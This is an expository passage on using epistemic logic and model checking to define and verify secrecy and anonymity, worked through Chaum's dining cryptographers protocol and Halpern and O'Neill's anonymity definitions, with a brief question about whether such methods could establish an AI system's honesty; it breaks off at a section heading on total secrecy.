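# Verifying secrecy and anonymity as limits on knowledge, and what this implies for checking AI honesty

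## What does it mean for a participant in a protocol to know something?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with statements about knowledge, such as "Alice knows that the door is locked" or "Bob does not know whether Alice knows it". Philosophers gave it its modern form from the 1960s on, and in the 1980s computer scientists began using it to reason about machines that exchange messages. A protocol is a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages. Epistemic logic suits security because many protocols are meant to keep someone from knowing what a message contains, who sent it, or which key is in use. A requirement that some agent does not know some fact is called an information-hiding property, where an agent is any participant or observer, including an attacker. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have built programs that check whether a model of a protocol meets such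 a requirement. A newer question is whether the same method could establish that an AI system is honest.

### The dinner

Chaum (1988), in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, tells of three cryptographers whose waiter informs them that somebody has already arranged to pay for their meal, anonymously. It may have been one of the three. It may have been the US National Security Agency (NSA). The diners would like to know which, but if one of them paid, the other two respect her wish to stay anonymous, so nobody can simply ask. They do this instead:

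1. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin behind a menu, so that only those two see it. That makes three coins, and each diner sees two of them.
2. Each diner compares her two coins. With heads written as 0 and tails as 1, she takes their XOR (exclusive or, written ⊕), which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.
3. Each diner announces her result aloud, except that a diner who paid announces the opposite. In other words, she announces the XOR of her two coins and her own "I paid" bit.
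4. Everyone takes the XOR of the three announcements. A result of 1 means that a diner paid, and 0 means that the NSA did.

The last step works because every coin enters exactly two of the announcements. A bit XORed with itself gives 0, so all three coins cancel and only the XOR of the three "I paid" bits remains. Pucella (2013) works this out line by line in *Knowledge and Security*. Chaum states that this assumes everyone follows the rules and only one party pays. If two diners paid, their bits would cancel too, and the table would conclude that the NSA had paid.

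Suppose the cryptographers are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and c01 is the coin that 0 and 1 share. Cryptographer 1 has paid, and the coins fall c01 = 1, c12 = 0, c20 = 1. Cryptographer 0 sees two 1s, has not paid, and announces 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0. Cryptographer 1 announces 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, where the last 1 is her payment. Cryptographer 2 announces 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. The XOR of 0, 0, 1 is 1, so one of the cryptographers paid, and cryptographer 0 knows that she did not. She cannot tell which of the other two paid because she has not seen c12, the coin they share.

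| | Payer | c01 | c20 | c12 (hidden from 0) | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | cryptographer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| An alternative | cryptographer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the alternative, cryptographer 1 announces 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0 and cryptographer 2 announces 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1. Everything cryptographer 0 can see or hear is the same in both rows.

Chaum covers every case in which one of the puzzled diner's colleagues paid. If her two coins match, one colleague says "same" and the other says "different". If the hidden coin also matches hers, the one who said "different" paid. Otherwise, the one who said "same" did. If her two coins differ, her colleagues both say the same word, and who paid again depends on the hidden coin. Because that coin is fair, both colleagues are equally likely to have paid.

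### From the dinner to a definition

To turn this into a definition, we have to specify what counts as cryptographer 0's evidence and what she compares it with. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) sets out the framework that much of the later work on protocols uses. It starts from an agent's *local state*, which is all the information the model gives the agent access to at a given moment. At the end of the dinner, cryptographer 0's local state consists of six bits: her own "I paid" bit, the coins c01 and c20, and the three announcements. In a security setting, a local state might include some initial information about keys, the messages the agent has sent and received, and perhaps a clock reading (Halpern and O'Neill, *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*).

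A *global state* consists of the local states of all the agents and the state of the environment, which includes everything else that is relevant, such as a message still in transit. A *run* is one complete possible execution of the system, formally a function from times to global states. A *point* (r, m) is a run r together with a time m. An *interpreted system* is a set of runs plus a rule that determines which basic facts, such as "cryptographer 1 paid" or "the key is n", are true at each point.

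The dinner has four possible payers (the three diners and the NSA), and the three coins can fall in eight ways, so there are 32 possible runs.

With these pieces in place the definition is short. Agent i *knows* p at a point if p is true at every point where i has the same local state as it has now. In symbols, with r_i(m) for agent i's local state at the point (r, m) and ⊨ for "makes true":

(I, r, m) ⊨ K_i p exactly when (I, r′, m′) ⊨ p for every point (r′, m′) of I with r′_i(m′) = r_i(m).

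Agent i *considers p possible*, written P_i p, when i does not know that p is false, so P_i p is shorthand for ¬K_i ¬p. Some papers, including *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007), use a different symbol with the same meaning.

Before the coins are tossed, cryptographer 0 knows only that she did not pay, which is consistent with 24 of the 32 runs. After she sees c01 and c20, six runs remain, because there are three possible payers (cryptographer 1, cryptographer 2, the NSA) and two possible values for the hidden coin. The announcements leave only the two runs shown in the table. Another diner paid in both, so K_0(paid_1 ∨ paid_2) holds. Cryptographer 1 paid in one run and cryptographer 2 in the other, so K_0 paid_1 and K_0 paid_2 are false, while P_0 paid_1 and P_0 paid_2 are true.

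The protocol aims for this pattern, which Lomuscio and Penczek write as a general requirement. If the announcements come out odd and diner i did not pay, then i knows that one of the other diners paid but does not know which one.

Applying the definition can also show that a participant knows facts we didn't set out to check. If the NSA or Cryptographer 0 pays, neither of the other two cryptographers inverts their announcement, so Cryptographer 0 can work out c12, the coin they share, from what they say. Only one run is then compatible with what she saw. This happens in 16 of the 32 runs. It does no harm here, because the coins are only meant to hide who paid, but a requirement that c12 stay secret would fail. A secrecy property therefore has to state exactly which fact must stay hidden, and from whom.

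Formulas can also be nested. Cryptographer 1, who paid, also considers only one run possible, and in that run cryptographer 0 cannot identify her as the payer. So K_1 ¬K_0 paid_1 holds, meaning cryptographer 1 knows that cryptographer 0 does not know she paid.

Chaum's argument used the fairness of the hidden coin, but the definition of K_i does not take likelihood into account. Neither do the usual computer models. *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (van der Meyden, 2016), for example, treats a toss as a free choice between 0 and 1. If c12 landed on 1 99% of the time, cryptographer 0 would have excellent grounds to suspect cryptographer 2, but every K_0 formula above would keep its truth value. Graded definitions of anonymity do account for likelihood.

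### Knowledge as information

By this definition, cryptographer 0 knows that a colleague paid if her local state includes the announcements, even if she has not computed their XOR or drawn that conclusion.

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) distinguishes two ways of attributing knowledge to a machine. The first is to look for a stored data structure that represents the fact, such as a database entry. The second is to look at the information the machine's state carries, given how the machine and its surroundings work, whether or not anything inside represents the fact. K_i is deliberately defined as knowledge of the second kind. The paper adds that a process cannot answer questions using this knowledge, because the notion is meant for a designer reasoning about the process from outside.

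An agent in this sense knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, consider the extreme case in which every agent has the same blank view at every point. Such an agent cannot tell any point from another, but it still knows whatever is true at all points of the system. Even a chair at the restaurant, modeled this way, would know that at most one diner paid.

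For security, it is mostly an advantage to define knowledge as everything that follows from what a participant has observed. If an attacker does not know who paid in this sense, no amount of reasoning will let them work it out from what they have seen. The definition is less suitable when a protocol relies on a calculation being too hard to carry out. Anyone who sees the product of two large primes counts as knowing the primes, because only one pair fits, even if they cannot compute them. Halpern and Moses concede that where knowledge should match what agents can actually do, the definition has to take account of their computing power.

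The definition also guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true, which bears more directly on honesty. The present point is always among the points that share the agent's present local state, so if p holds at all of those points, it holds at the present one. Halpern and Moses treat the truth of what is known as the key property that separates knowledge from belief, since beliefs may be false.

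They do define a looser notion that could serve as belief. The modeller assigns to each agent at each point a set of facts that the agent "believes", and the only condition is that the set depends on the agent's history. Once someone has written down the runs and the local states, what each agent knows follows without further decisions, but the modeller still has to specify what each agent believes in this looser sense.

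### What an agent sees and what it remembers

In practice, the local states come from a finite description of the system, in which the modeller specifies what each agent can see. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) describes such a model as a set of states, some marked as initial; a relation that gives which states can follow which; and, for each agent i, an *observation function* O_i that gives what the agent sees in each state. An agent cannot tell apart two states in which its observation is the same.

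That defines what the agent sees at an instant, but not what it retains. Huang and van der Meyden distinguish three options for the agent's local state: the current observation alone, the current observation together with the time, or the whole sequence of observations from the start, O_i(s0), O_i(s1), …, O_i(sm). The last option is called *perfect recall*.

In a single round of the dinner, the choice does not affect who knows what about the payer, because the coins and announcements are all still in view at the end. It matters when the diners send longer messages, which Chaum has them do by repeating the round, with the sender inverting her announcement whenever the next bit of her message is a 1. Suppose that a model reuses the same variables in every round. After round two, a listener whose local state is only the current observation no longer has the announcements from round one. The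 formula "the listener does not know the first bit" is then true, but only because the modeller gave the listener no memory. A real listener who wrote down the announcements would know the bit.

*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) uses perfect recall for security analyses because the concern there is the most that an agent could extract from what it observes. This assumption is conservative. Halpern and Moses point out that an agent's complete history distinguishes at least as much as any other view of the system the agent could have. So if an agent with perfect recall does not know who paid, an agent that remembers less does not know either. However, perfect recall is an idealisation, since it in general takes unlimited memory, and it makes the computation heavier, since the program has to keep track of every past observation.

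Written out as a model, the dinner is very short. van der Meyden gives each cryptographer i, for any number n of diners, three instructions:

```
coin_i := rand
left_(i+1 mod n) := coin_i
say_i := paid_i ⊕ coin_i ⊕ left_i
```

Diner i tosses a coin, shows it to her neighbour, and makes her announcement. She observes the variables paid_i, coin_i and left_i, and all the announcements say_0 to say_(n−1). The initial condition is that at most one diner paid.

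The result of the analysis depends on which variables each participant is listed as observing. In the three-diner case, if coin_1 is added to cryptographer 0's list, she always knows who paid. Wrongly leaving out a variable is worse than wrongly including one, because it makes the protocol look more anonymous than it is. If the real cryptographer 1 blushes when she lies and the model has no variable for blushing, the analysis will show anonymity that doesn't exist in practice.

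Even for a simple system, the modeller must choose what to include in each participant's local state. Fagin and colleagues call getting a good representation of a system "far more of an art than a science". In one example from their textbook, a sender must get one bit to a receiver over a line that can lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver, once it has the bit, keeps sending acknowledgements forever. The sender has four local states (its bit is 0 or 1, and an acknowledgement has arrived or has not), and the receiver has three (nothing yet, 0, or 1). This model is enough to show that the receiver knows the bit once it has received it, that after an acknowledgement the sender knows that the receiver knows, and that the receiver never learns whether any acknowledgement got through. Fagin and colleagues could also have included a count of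 how often the sender has sent the bit, or a description of the protocol in the receiver's state, but they left these out because their analysis did not need them.

### Why one execution is not enough

To verify a system by *model checking*, one writes the system as a mathematical model M and the desired property as a logical formula φ, and a computer program computes whether φ holds in M. Lomuscio and Penczek describe the traditional form, in which the formulas are about time, for example that the system never reaches a deadlock or that every request eventually gets an answer. An *epistemic model checker* also accepts formulas that contain K_i. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden explain that one such checker, MCK, takes as input the variables, the agents and what each observes, a condition on the initial states, and the program that each agent follows. From these it generates the runs and computes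 whether the formula holds at the start of every one. When a formula fails, a model checker can produce a run that violates it, which is often more useful to the designer than the verdict. Checking all the runs requires efficient algorithms, because a table of just twenty diners has about 22 million runs.

This differs from testing, where someone tries a number of executions and looks for violations. Testing works for many properties, at least in principle. For example, a single recorded evening either violates "No diner announces twice" or does not. This is a safety property, which requires that no execution ever reaches a bad state, and Pucella describes such properties as ones that a checker can examine one execution at a time. But to check a property about knowledge, it has to examine each execution in the context of all the others.

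What a participant knows depends on which executions are possible, as well as on the one that occurs. Suppose that on the evening cryptographer 1 paid, c12 was weighted so that it always landed on 0. The coins fall as before and the diners still announce 0, 0, 1. But the second row of the table requires c12 = 1, so it is no longer a possible execution. Only the first row remains, so K_0 paid_1 is true and the payer is no longer anonymous, at least with respect to a colleague who knows the coin is weighted. With a fair coin, the same events leave K_0 paid_1 false, because the execution in the second row could have occurred.

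To show that an agent does *not* know a fact at one point, it is therefore enough to find a second run in which the agent has the same local state and the fact is false. To show this for the whole protocol, we must find such a run for every point, and each must be one the system could really produce. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden conclude that any change to a protocol can change what its participants know, because it changes the set of runs. Comparing runs also takes a lot of computation. Pucella, reviewing nearly three decades of work, judges that epistemic logic has done better at defining security properties than at verifying them, and notes that practical tools often check an easier safety property instead.

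All of this assumes that someone can say what the runs are. That is reasonable for a protocol, because the designer, or an analyst who has the rules, can write the model and say what each variable means. Even honesty can be built into the model as an assumption. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi discuss an earlier model of communicating robots in which all messages are assumed to be honest, so Alice sends Bob a message only if she knows it is true. No one had to find out whether Alice was honest, because the modellers had excluded every run in which she was not.

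When an AI system has learned its behaviour from data, its honesty has to be established. Its answers are honest if they report what it believes, but runs and local states do not define belief. No designer wrote down the system's internal states or what they mean, so it is unclear whether a method that depends on hand-written models can support a claim that the system is honest.

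## How is anonymity stated as a limit on what an observer knows?

The requirement for the dinner covers only three diners and one bill. Halpern and O'Neill generalise it by asking of any information-hiding property what has to stay hidden, from whom, and how well. Anonymity requires hiding the link between an action and the agent who performs it from an observer, who may be an outsider or another participant. The definitions differ mostly in how well the link must be hidden.

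### Who could have done it

Halpern and O'Neill write θ(i, a) for "agent i has performed action a, or will perform it later in the run". Their weakest definition is *minimal anonymity*. Agent i's performing a is minimally anonymous with respect to an observer j if

I ⊨ ¬K_j θ(i, a)

where "I ⊨" means that the formula is true at every point of the interpreted system I. So for every point there must be one with the same local state for j at which i has not done a and never will. Restricting the requirement to runs in which i does perform a would change nothing, because an observer can only know what is true.

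The formula θ(i, a) also covers actions that i has yet to perform. An earlier version of Halpern and O'Neill's paper used the perhaps more natural δ(i, a), "i has performed a", which fails if j receives a signal whenever i is going to perform a but never finds out when i actually does it. Then j never knows that i has performed a, so ¬K_j δ(i, a) always holds, even though j knows who is responsible. With θ, the signal breaks anonymity, as it should. The choice makes no difference at the dinner, since the payer has paid before the first coin is tossed.

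Minimal anonymity is compatible with j having narrowed the suspects down to i and one other person. *Total anonymity* is much stronger:

I ⊨ θ(i, a) ⇒ ⋀_{i′≠j} P_j θ(i′, a)

The large ⋀ stands for "and", repeated over every agent i′ other than j. If i performs the action, then for each of these agents, j must consider it possible that this agent is the one who performs it. Using δ here would be too strict in some systems. Suppose the observer j knows that agent 1 could act only at time 1, agent 2 only at time 2, and so on. At time 3, j can consider it possible that agent 4 is the one who performs the action, but not that agent 4 has already performed it.

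Halpern and O'Neill prove that total anonymity implies minimal anonymity if the system has at least three agents and at most one agent performs the action in any run. Suppose i performs a, and let i′ be an agent other than i and the observer j. By total anonymity, j cannot distinguish the present point from some point at which i′ performs a. Since at most one agent performs a in any run, i does not perform it there, so j does not know that i performed it.

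With only two agents, i and j, there is no i′ to pick, so total anonymity requires only that j consider it possible that i performed a. This is trivially true when i did perform it. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, a student with one roommate cannot leave dirty dishes anonymously, but with two roommates she might. The other condition rules out a case in which three agents besides j, including i, all perform a and j knows it. Total anonymity holds there because j considers each of them a possible performer, yet j knows that i did it. If an action can recur, the modeller can number its occurrences and ask whether each one is anonymous.

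Total anonymity is often too much to ask. If we add a stranger at the next table to the model of the dinner, total anonymity fails at once, since none of the diners thinks that the stranger paid. A more useful definition names the agents who should remain under suspicion, the *anonymity set* S. The action is *anonymous up to S* with respect to j if

I ⊨ θ(i, a) ⇒ ⋀_{i′∈S} P_j θ(i′, a)

Herbivore, an anonymous messaging system, divides its users into cliques that each run the dining cryptographers protocol, so a sender is anonymous up to her own clique. Cliques change, and a user may care only that hers is large enough. For this there is *k-anonymity*, which requires some set of k suspects at every point but not always the same one:

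I ⊨ θ(i, a) ⇒ ⋁_{S: |S|=k} ⋀_{i′∈S} P_j θ(i′, a)

Here ⋁ means "or", taken over all sets of k agents. If every clique has at least k members, Herbivore provides k-anonymity whoever is in them.

The anonymity part of the dinner's specification uses anonymity up to a set. Among themselves, the diners should be anonymous up to everyone but the observer, and with respect to an outsider o they should be anonymous up to all three. Halpern and O'Neill write this as one formula for each diner i, counting around the table so that 0 follows 2:

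I ⊨ θ(i, paid) ⇒ P_{i+1} θ(i+2, paid) ∧ P_{i+2} θ(i+1, paid) ∧ P_o θ(i+1, paid) ∧ P_o θ(i+2, paid)

If cryptographer 1 paid and the diners announced 0, 0, 1, anonymity requires cryptographer 2 to consider it possible that 0 paid, cryptographer 0 to consider it possible that 2 paid, and the outsider to consider both possible. The formula needs no clause requiring them to consider it possible that cryptographer 1 paid, because an observer can never rule out what actually happened. The outsider's part of the formula holds because she sees no coins, which leaves her with six possible runs, two for each payer.

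Three diners who said nothing would also satisfy this formula, so the requirement that they find out whether one of them paid needs its own formula.

### When possible is not enough

In a system with 102 agents, suppose the observer assigns probability 0.99 to agent i having performed the action and 0.0001 to each of the other 100 agents. Total anonymity can still hold, because the observer considers everyone a possible culprit. Halpern and O'Neill remark that i might not be very happy with this guarantee. The guarantee could be enough if she only needs to be sure that nobody can *prove* she did it, but often she will want more.

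The modeller assigns a probability measure μ to the runs. At any point, j's probability for a fact about the run is its probability under μ given j's local state, which Halpern and O'Neill write as Pr_j. To calculate it, one discards the runs that j can rule out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Using probability gives a second reason to prefer θ to δ. If j does not know what time it is, a single run may contain points before and after the action that she cannot tell apart, and δ, "i has already done it", may then have no well-defined probability. θ avoids this problem because it is true or false of a whole run.

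For a threshold α below 1, the action is *α-anonymous* with respect to j if

I ⊨ θ(i, a) ⇒ Pr_j θ(i, a) < α

The condition "if i performs a" restricts this definition to runs where i performs a. Without it, even in runs where i did not perform a, j would have to assign a low probability to i having done so. That would protect the innocent from suspicion, which is a different aim from anonymity.

A low threshold still does not settle the matter. Suppose that there are 1002 agents, and Alice assigns probability 0.1 to Bob and 0.0009 to each of the 1000 others. Bob is 0.11-anonymous, which sounds reassuring. But he is about 111 times as likely as anyone else, so an investigator would start with him. What exposes Bob is how he compares with the other suspects. Halpern and O'Neill therefore define *strong probabilistic anonymity up to S*, which requires equal probabilities across the whole set:

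I ⊨ θ(i, a) ⇒ Pr_j θ(i, a) = Pr_j θ(i′, a), for each i′ in S

They note that this requirement could be relaxed so that the probabilities need only be nearly equal. Others have quantified the information a system leaks using entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

The dinner shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose that each diner is equally likely to pay and that c01 and c20 are fair, but c12 lands on 1 with probability 0.9, and everyone knows this. As before, cryptographer 0 sees two 1s and hears 0, 0, 1. Two runs remain possible: either cryptographer 1 paid and c12 is 0, or cryptographer 2 paid and c12 is 1. Only the bias of c12 makes one more likely than the other, so their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The specification above still holds in every run, even though cryptographer 0 can be 90% confident that cryptographer 2 paid.

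She would be wrong this evening, because cryptographer 1 paid and the coin landed on its less likely side. Over many dinners where a colleague paid, she would pick the right one nine times out of ten. With respect to her, the protocol is α-anonymous only for α above 0.9, and it is not strongly probabilistically anonymous up to her two colleagues.

The other observers gain nothing from the same coin:

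| Observer | Coins the observer cannot see | Probabilities for the suspects when one of them paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographer 0 | c12 (weighted) | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Cryptographer 1 | c20 (fair) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Cryptographer 2 | c01 (fair) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Outsider | all three | 1/3 each |

Cryptographers 1 and 2 see c12, and the coin each of them cannot see is fair. For each suspect, one run with c12 = 0 and one with c12 = 1 match what the outsider observes, so the weighting affects all three suspects equally.

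Even the possibility formula fails when a coin can land only one way, as it did when c12 always fell on 0. *CSP and Anonymity*, by Schneider and Sidiropoulos, shows that the cryptographers don't need to know which coin it is. Suppose they know only that one of the three coins has two heads. If cryptographer 0 sees two tails, the coin hidden from her must be heads, so she can tell which colleague paid.

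People who design anonymity systems had their own vocabulary for degrees of suspicion. Crowds, which Reiter and Rubin described in 1998, hides who is requesting a web page by passing the request through randomly chosen users. Halpern and O'Neill translate three of its terms:

- A sender has *possible innocence* if there is a nontrivial probability that someone else is the real sender. This corresponds to minimal anonymity, or to α-anonymity for some α a little below 1.
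- A sender has *probable innocence* if she appears no more likely to be the originator than not to be. Halpern and O'Neill identify this with 0.5-anonymity, and Crowds provides it for web requests under reasonable assumptions.
- A sender is *beyond suspicion* if she appears no more likely than any other potential sender, so Pr_j θ(i, a) ≤ Pr_j θ(i′, a) for each i′ in the set.

Probable innocence and α-anonymity differ slightly at the boundary. At a dinner with fair coins, cryptographer 0 assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 that the real payer paid, which satisfies the wording of probable innocence in Crowds but not the strict inequality in α-anonymity. Being beyond suspicion is also weaker than strong probabilistic anonymity. On the evening when the weighted coin fell on 0, cryptographer 1 had paid but was beyond suspicion, because cryptographer 2 looked more likely to have paid.

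Crowds routes at random, so its protection can also fail outright in some runs. A designer can require that those runs have a very small total probability under μ, and probabilistic model checkers can compute that probability.

### What the observer already believed

Requiring equal probabilities can be unreasonable. If someone gives Cornell University $5,000,000 anonymously, few people could have afforded it, and some of those have known ties to Cornell. No protocol can make an informed observer think all the possible donors are equally likely. The donor can reasonably expect that the observer learns nothing further about who gave the money.

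Halpern and O'Neill call this *conditional anonymity*. Let E be the fact that somebody other than j performs a. Then the requirement is

I ⊨ K_j E ⇒ Pr_j θ(i, a) = μ(θ(i, a) | E)

Once j knows that somebody else did it (E), the probability she assigns to i having done it must be the same as if she had learned only E. Halpern and O'Neill also give a version in which the modeller replaces E with any fact that j is allowed to learn, such as the size of the donation or the text of an anonymous review.

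Suppose cryptographer 0 is known to be generous, so that if a diner pays, the probability is 0.8 that she does and 0.1 for each of the others. After a dinner with fair coins at which a diner paid, an outsider's probabilities should still be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If cryptographer 0 paid, each of her colleagues should assign her a probability of 0.8/0.9, about 0.89, and the other colleague about 0.11. Strong probabilistic anonymity fails here because of the unequal starting probabilities, not the protocol, and Halpern and O'Neill point out that Chaum's original proof establishes conditional anonymity. The weighted coin violates conditional anonymity, because with equally generous diners each colleague's probability for cryptographer 0 should stay at 0.5, but the protocol moves it to 0.9 and 0.1.

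So conditional anonymity measures what the protocol reveals beyond what people already knew. It can hold even when nobody is anonymous. If everyone knows in advance that cryptographer 1 always pays, the protocol reveals nothing new about her, so she has conditional anonymity without even minimal anonymity.

Syverson and Stubblebine (1999), in *Group Principals and the Formalization of Anonymity*, doubted that probabilities would be worth the trouble. They argued that probabilities are often hard to assign, because they depend on how users behave and an active attacker can change that behaviour. They also expected probabilities to make specification and analysis much harder. Carelessly assigned probabilities can be misleading too. Suppose that 99 out of 100 remailers (servers that forward mail anonymously) pass on only one client's messages to a second remailer. The probability that a message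 leaving the second remailer comes from that client depends on how much mail each remailer sends, so it is not necessarily 99%.

The objection is much stronger for mail traffic than for the dining cryptographers, where the designer chose the coins and knows their probabilities. Adding probability to the definitions is easy, as Halpern and O'Neill show. Finding a μ that describes real users is hard, and a wrong μ can make a protocol look safer than it is.

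### Other ways to write it down

Syverson and Stubblebine were themselves using the logic of knowledge, and as far as they knew they were the first to apply it to anonymity. Their special contribution is the *group principal*, a set of agents that the logic treats as a single agent. They distinguish four kinds:

- A collective group knows whatever its members could work out by pooling what they know.
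- An and-group knows what every member knows.
- An or-group knows what at least one member knows.
- A threshold group, with threshold n, knows whatever some n or more of its members could work out by pooling.

This matters when participants collude. Suppose four cryptographers sit around the table, with a coin between each pair of neighbours. If two neighbours pool what they saw, one coin is still hidden from them, so they cannot tell which of the other two paid. Two diners who sit opposite each other have together seen all four coins, so they can identify the payer, although neither could alone. With a threshold group, one can state directly that no two of the payer's colleagues may together identify her. In Halpern and O'Neill's framework, the modeller would add an observer for each coalition, whose local state combines those of its members.

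Syverson and Stubblebine also name the attacker's successes. A fact φ(P) that should be hidden about P is *exposed* if the intruder I knows it, written K_I φ(P). P is among at most n suspects if the intruder knows that φ is true of P or of one of n − 1 others, and among at least n if the intruder considers φ possible for each of them. An implication can combine the two bounds, so that even if the intruder has narrowed the field to m suspects, it cannot get below n. Halpern and O'Neill observe that the logic lacks a semantics that would show its many axioms to be sound.

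Schneider and Sidiropoulos had already defined anonymity without mentioning knowledge at all. They use CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language for describing systems by the events they can perform. A *trace* is a sequence of such events, and a process P corresponds to the set of its possible traces. Let A be the set of events that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as "0 gives" and "1 gives". The function f_A replaces every event in A with the same dummy event, and f_A⁻¹ turns each dummy back into every event it could have stood for. P is *strongly anonymous* on A if

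f_A⁻¹(f_A(P)) = P

so that swapping one event in A for another always produces a trace that P could have performed anyway.

Suppose a charity has two possible donors. Donor 0 always gives 5, donor 1 always gives 10, and the charity then publishes its thanks. Swapping the donors produces a trace in which donor 0 gives 10, which cannot happen, so the amount identifies the donor. If the observer cannot see the money, the donor is anonymous again. The same is true if she sees only a sealed envelope, unless donor 1 always sends two envelopes. Schneider and Sidiropoulos describe such limited views with operations on the process that hide an event, rename it to something less specific, or mask it with similar events from elsewhere.

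Halpern and O'Neill prove that this definition is equivalent to anonymity up to a set, provided that the action happens at most once and the observer sees everything except which event in A occurred. The benefit of CSP is therefore practical, because existing tools can check the equation automatically, as Schneider and Sidiropoulos did for the dinner. But the definition's strength can't be adjusted, and Schneider and Sidiropoulos concede that it is too strong for elections. It requires that any two votes could have come from the same person, which a sound voting system has to prevent.

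Hughes and Shmatikov, in *Information Hiding, Anonymity and Privacy*, wanted to specify systems in a language such as CSP and still state what is hidden as easily as in a logic of knowledge. They treat the secret as a function, for example the function f from messages to their senders, and ask what an attacker can learn about it. Their *function view* records three things:

- For each message, which agents might have sent it (the graph of f).
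- Which agents have definitely sent something (its image).
- Which messages definitely came from the same sender (its kernel).

If the attacker always has at least k candidates for each sender, the system provides k-anonymity. The image and the kernel can also expose information. A web-based email account may hide its owner from everyone, but all the messages sent from it visibly share a sender, so identifying the author of one identifies the author of all. To prevent this, the system must hide the kernel completely. In an online chatroom, the list of users may be public even though nobody can tell who posted what. The attacker then knows the set of suspects, as in an Agatha Christie novel. If the system hides the image completely, the attacker cannot establish that any particular person took part. Hughes and Shmatikov compare this to a Georges Simenon novel, in which anyone in a city of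 millions might be involved.

Halpern and O'Neill sketch how to express the linking of messages in their own framework, where an observer cannot link two actions if she considers it possible that different agents performed them. Function views mainly give a designer a systematic list of what might leak, which she could otherwise overlook. They do not cover likelihood, and Hughes and Shmatikov set aside the case of an observer who gives one candidate 90% and another 10%, as cryptographer 0 does after a toss of the weighted coin.

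### Hiding who, and hiding what

An election has to hide more than which person cast a given ballot. It also has to hide which candidate a given person chose. Tsukada, Mano and colleagues (2010), in *Anonymity, Privacy, Onymity, and Identity*, build on Halpern and O'Neill's definitions and on earlier work by Mano and others to treat these as mirror images. Exchanging agents and actions in the definition of anonymity up to a set gives *privacy up to a set B of actions*:

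I ⊨ θ(i, a) ⇒ ⋀_{a′∈B} P_j θ(i, a′)

For all j can tell, i might have performed any action in B. (Hughes and Shmatikov use "privacy" differently, for hiding a relationship between agents, such as being a clinic's patient.)

*Role interchangeability* means that if agent i did action a and agent i′ did action a′, then the observer j considers it possible that i did a′ and i′ did a. In a vote, the observer must consider it possible that any two voters cast each other's ballots. Under certain conditions, role interchangeability implies both anonymity and privacy, so one proof can establish that voters are anonymous and that their votes are private. Mano and colleagues used this approach for an electronic voting protocol called FOO.

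The conditions are needed because, if everyone votes for the same candidate and the totals are public, everybody knows how everybody voted, even though any two voters could have swapped ballots without changing anything. The privacy result therefore covers only candidates who are certain to receive at least one vote. The mirror image also suits elections because its proof assumes that each person performs only one action, as an election requires. Halpern and O'Neill's original proof that total anonymity implies minimal anonymity assumes that only one agent performs the action, but many people normally vote for the same candidate.

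Tsukada and colleagues then negate what follows the arrow to obtain properties of *disclosure*. The strongest is θ(i, a) ⇒ K_j θ(i, a), meaning that whenever i does a, j knows it. A system can require hiding from one observer and disclosure to another. With a group signature, outsiders learn only that some member of the group signed a message, while a designated authority can identify the signer if there is a dispute. Weak forms of hiding and disclosure are compatible even for a single observer. A detective who has cleared one of three suspects has learned something about who did it, but may still not know which of the other two it was.

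Two systems that each provide anonymity and privacy can lose both when combined. *An Epistemic Approach to Compositional Reasoning about Anonymity and Privacy* (Tsukada, Sakurada and colleagues, 2013) describes a bulletin board on which members register pseudonyms and then post under them. An observer may consider it possible that any member holds any pseudonym, and that any pseudonym posted any article. But if she also knows that a certain member would never write a certain article, she can rule out that combination, so the board as a whole provides neither anonymity nor privacy up to the full sets of members and articles. The paper shows that the guarantees carry over if the two phases satisfy suitable independence assumptions.

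### When the message is the evidence

On a bulletin board, the content of an unsigned post can also identify its author. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) extends epistemic logic to cover messages like an unsigned note on a blackboard. It assumes that whoever writes a note knows it to be true, so readers of a note that p learn that someone among them knows p. If they also know that only one person could have known p, they can identify the writer.

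Two possible authors are not enough either, because each knows whether she wrote the note, so the one who did not can identify the one who did. A safe note needs at least three possible authors, and even three may not be enough. Suppose that a, b and c all know p, but a thinks it possible that c does not. If c did not, b would recognise a note from a, so a cannot be sure that writing is safe and therefore stays silent. b and c both know that a will stay silent, which leaves only the two of them as possible authors, so neither can write safely.

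Ågotnes and colleagues count p as safe to announce if at least three agents know p, at least three agents know that at least three know p, and so on without end. The three can differ at each step. They prove that if everyone knows the author meant to stay anonymous, announcing p in an anonymous note has the same effect as publicly announcing that p is safe. Readers can then learn more than p alone, because they can also rule out every situation in which a careful author would have kept quiet.

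## What does it mean that an attacker does not know a key?

Most protocols hide information by encrypting it, so everything depends on keeping the key secret. "Secret" can mean at least three things here:

- The attacker cannot derive the key from the messages it has.
- The attacker does not know which value the key has.
- The attacker learns nothing at all that depends on the key.

Suppose a key consists of 128 random bits, and a faulty program broadcasts the first 127. The attacker then knows many facts that depend on the key, so the third requirement fails. The second still holds because two values of the key remain possible, although a real attacker would try both.

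Whether the first requirement holds depends on what the modeller lets the attacker do. Modellers usually choose the *symbolic* or *Dolev-Yao* attacker, who controls the network and can read, intercept and forge messages, but can open an encrypted message only with the right key. As Pucella explains, this attacker has no access to the individual bits of a message. A key is an indivisible symbol, so the model cannot represent a leak of 127 bits out of 128.

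### Total secrecy

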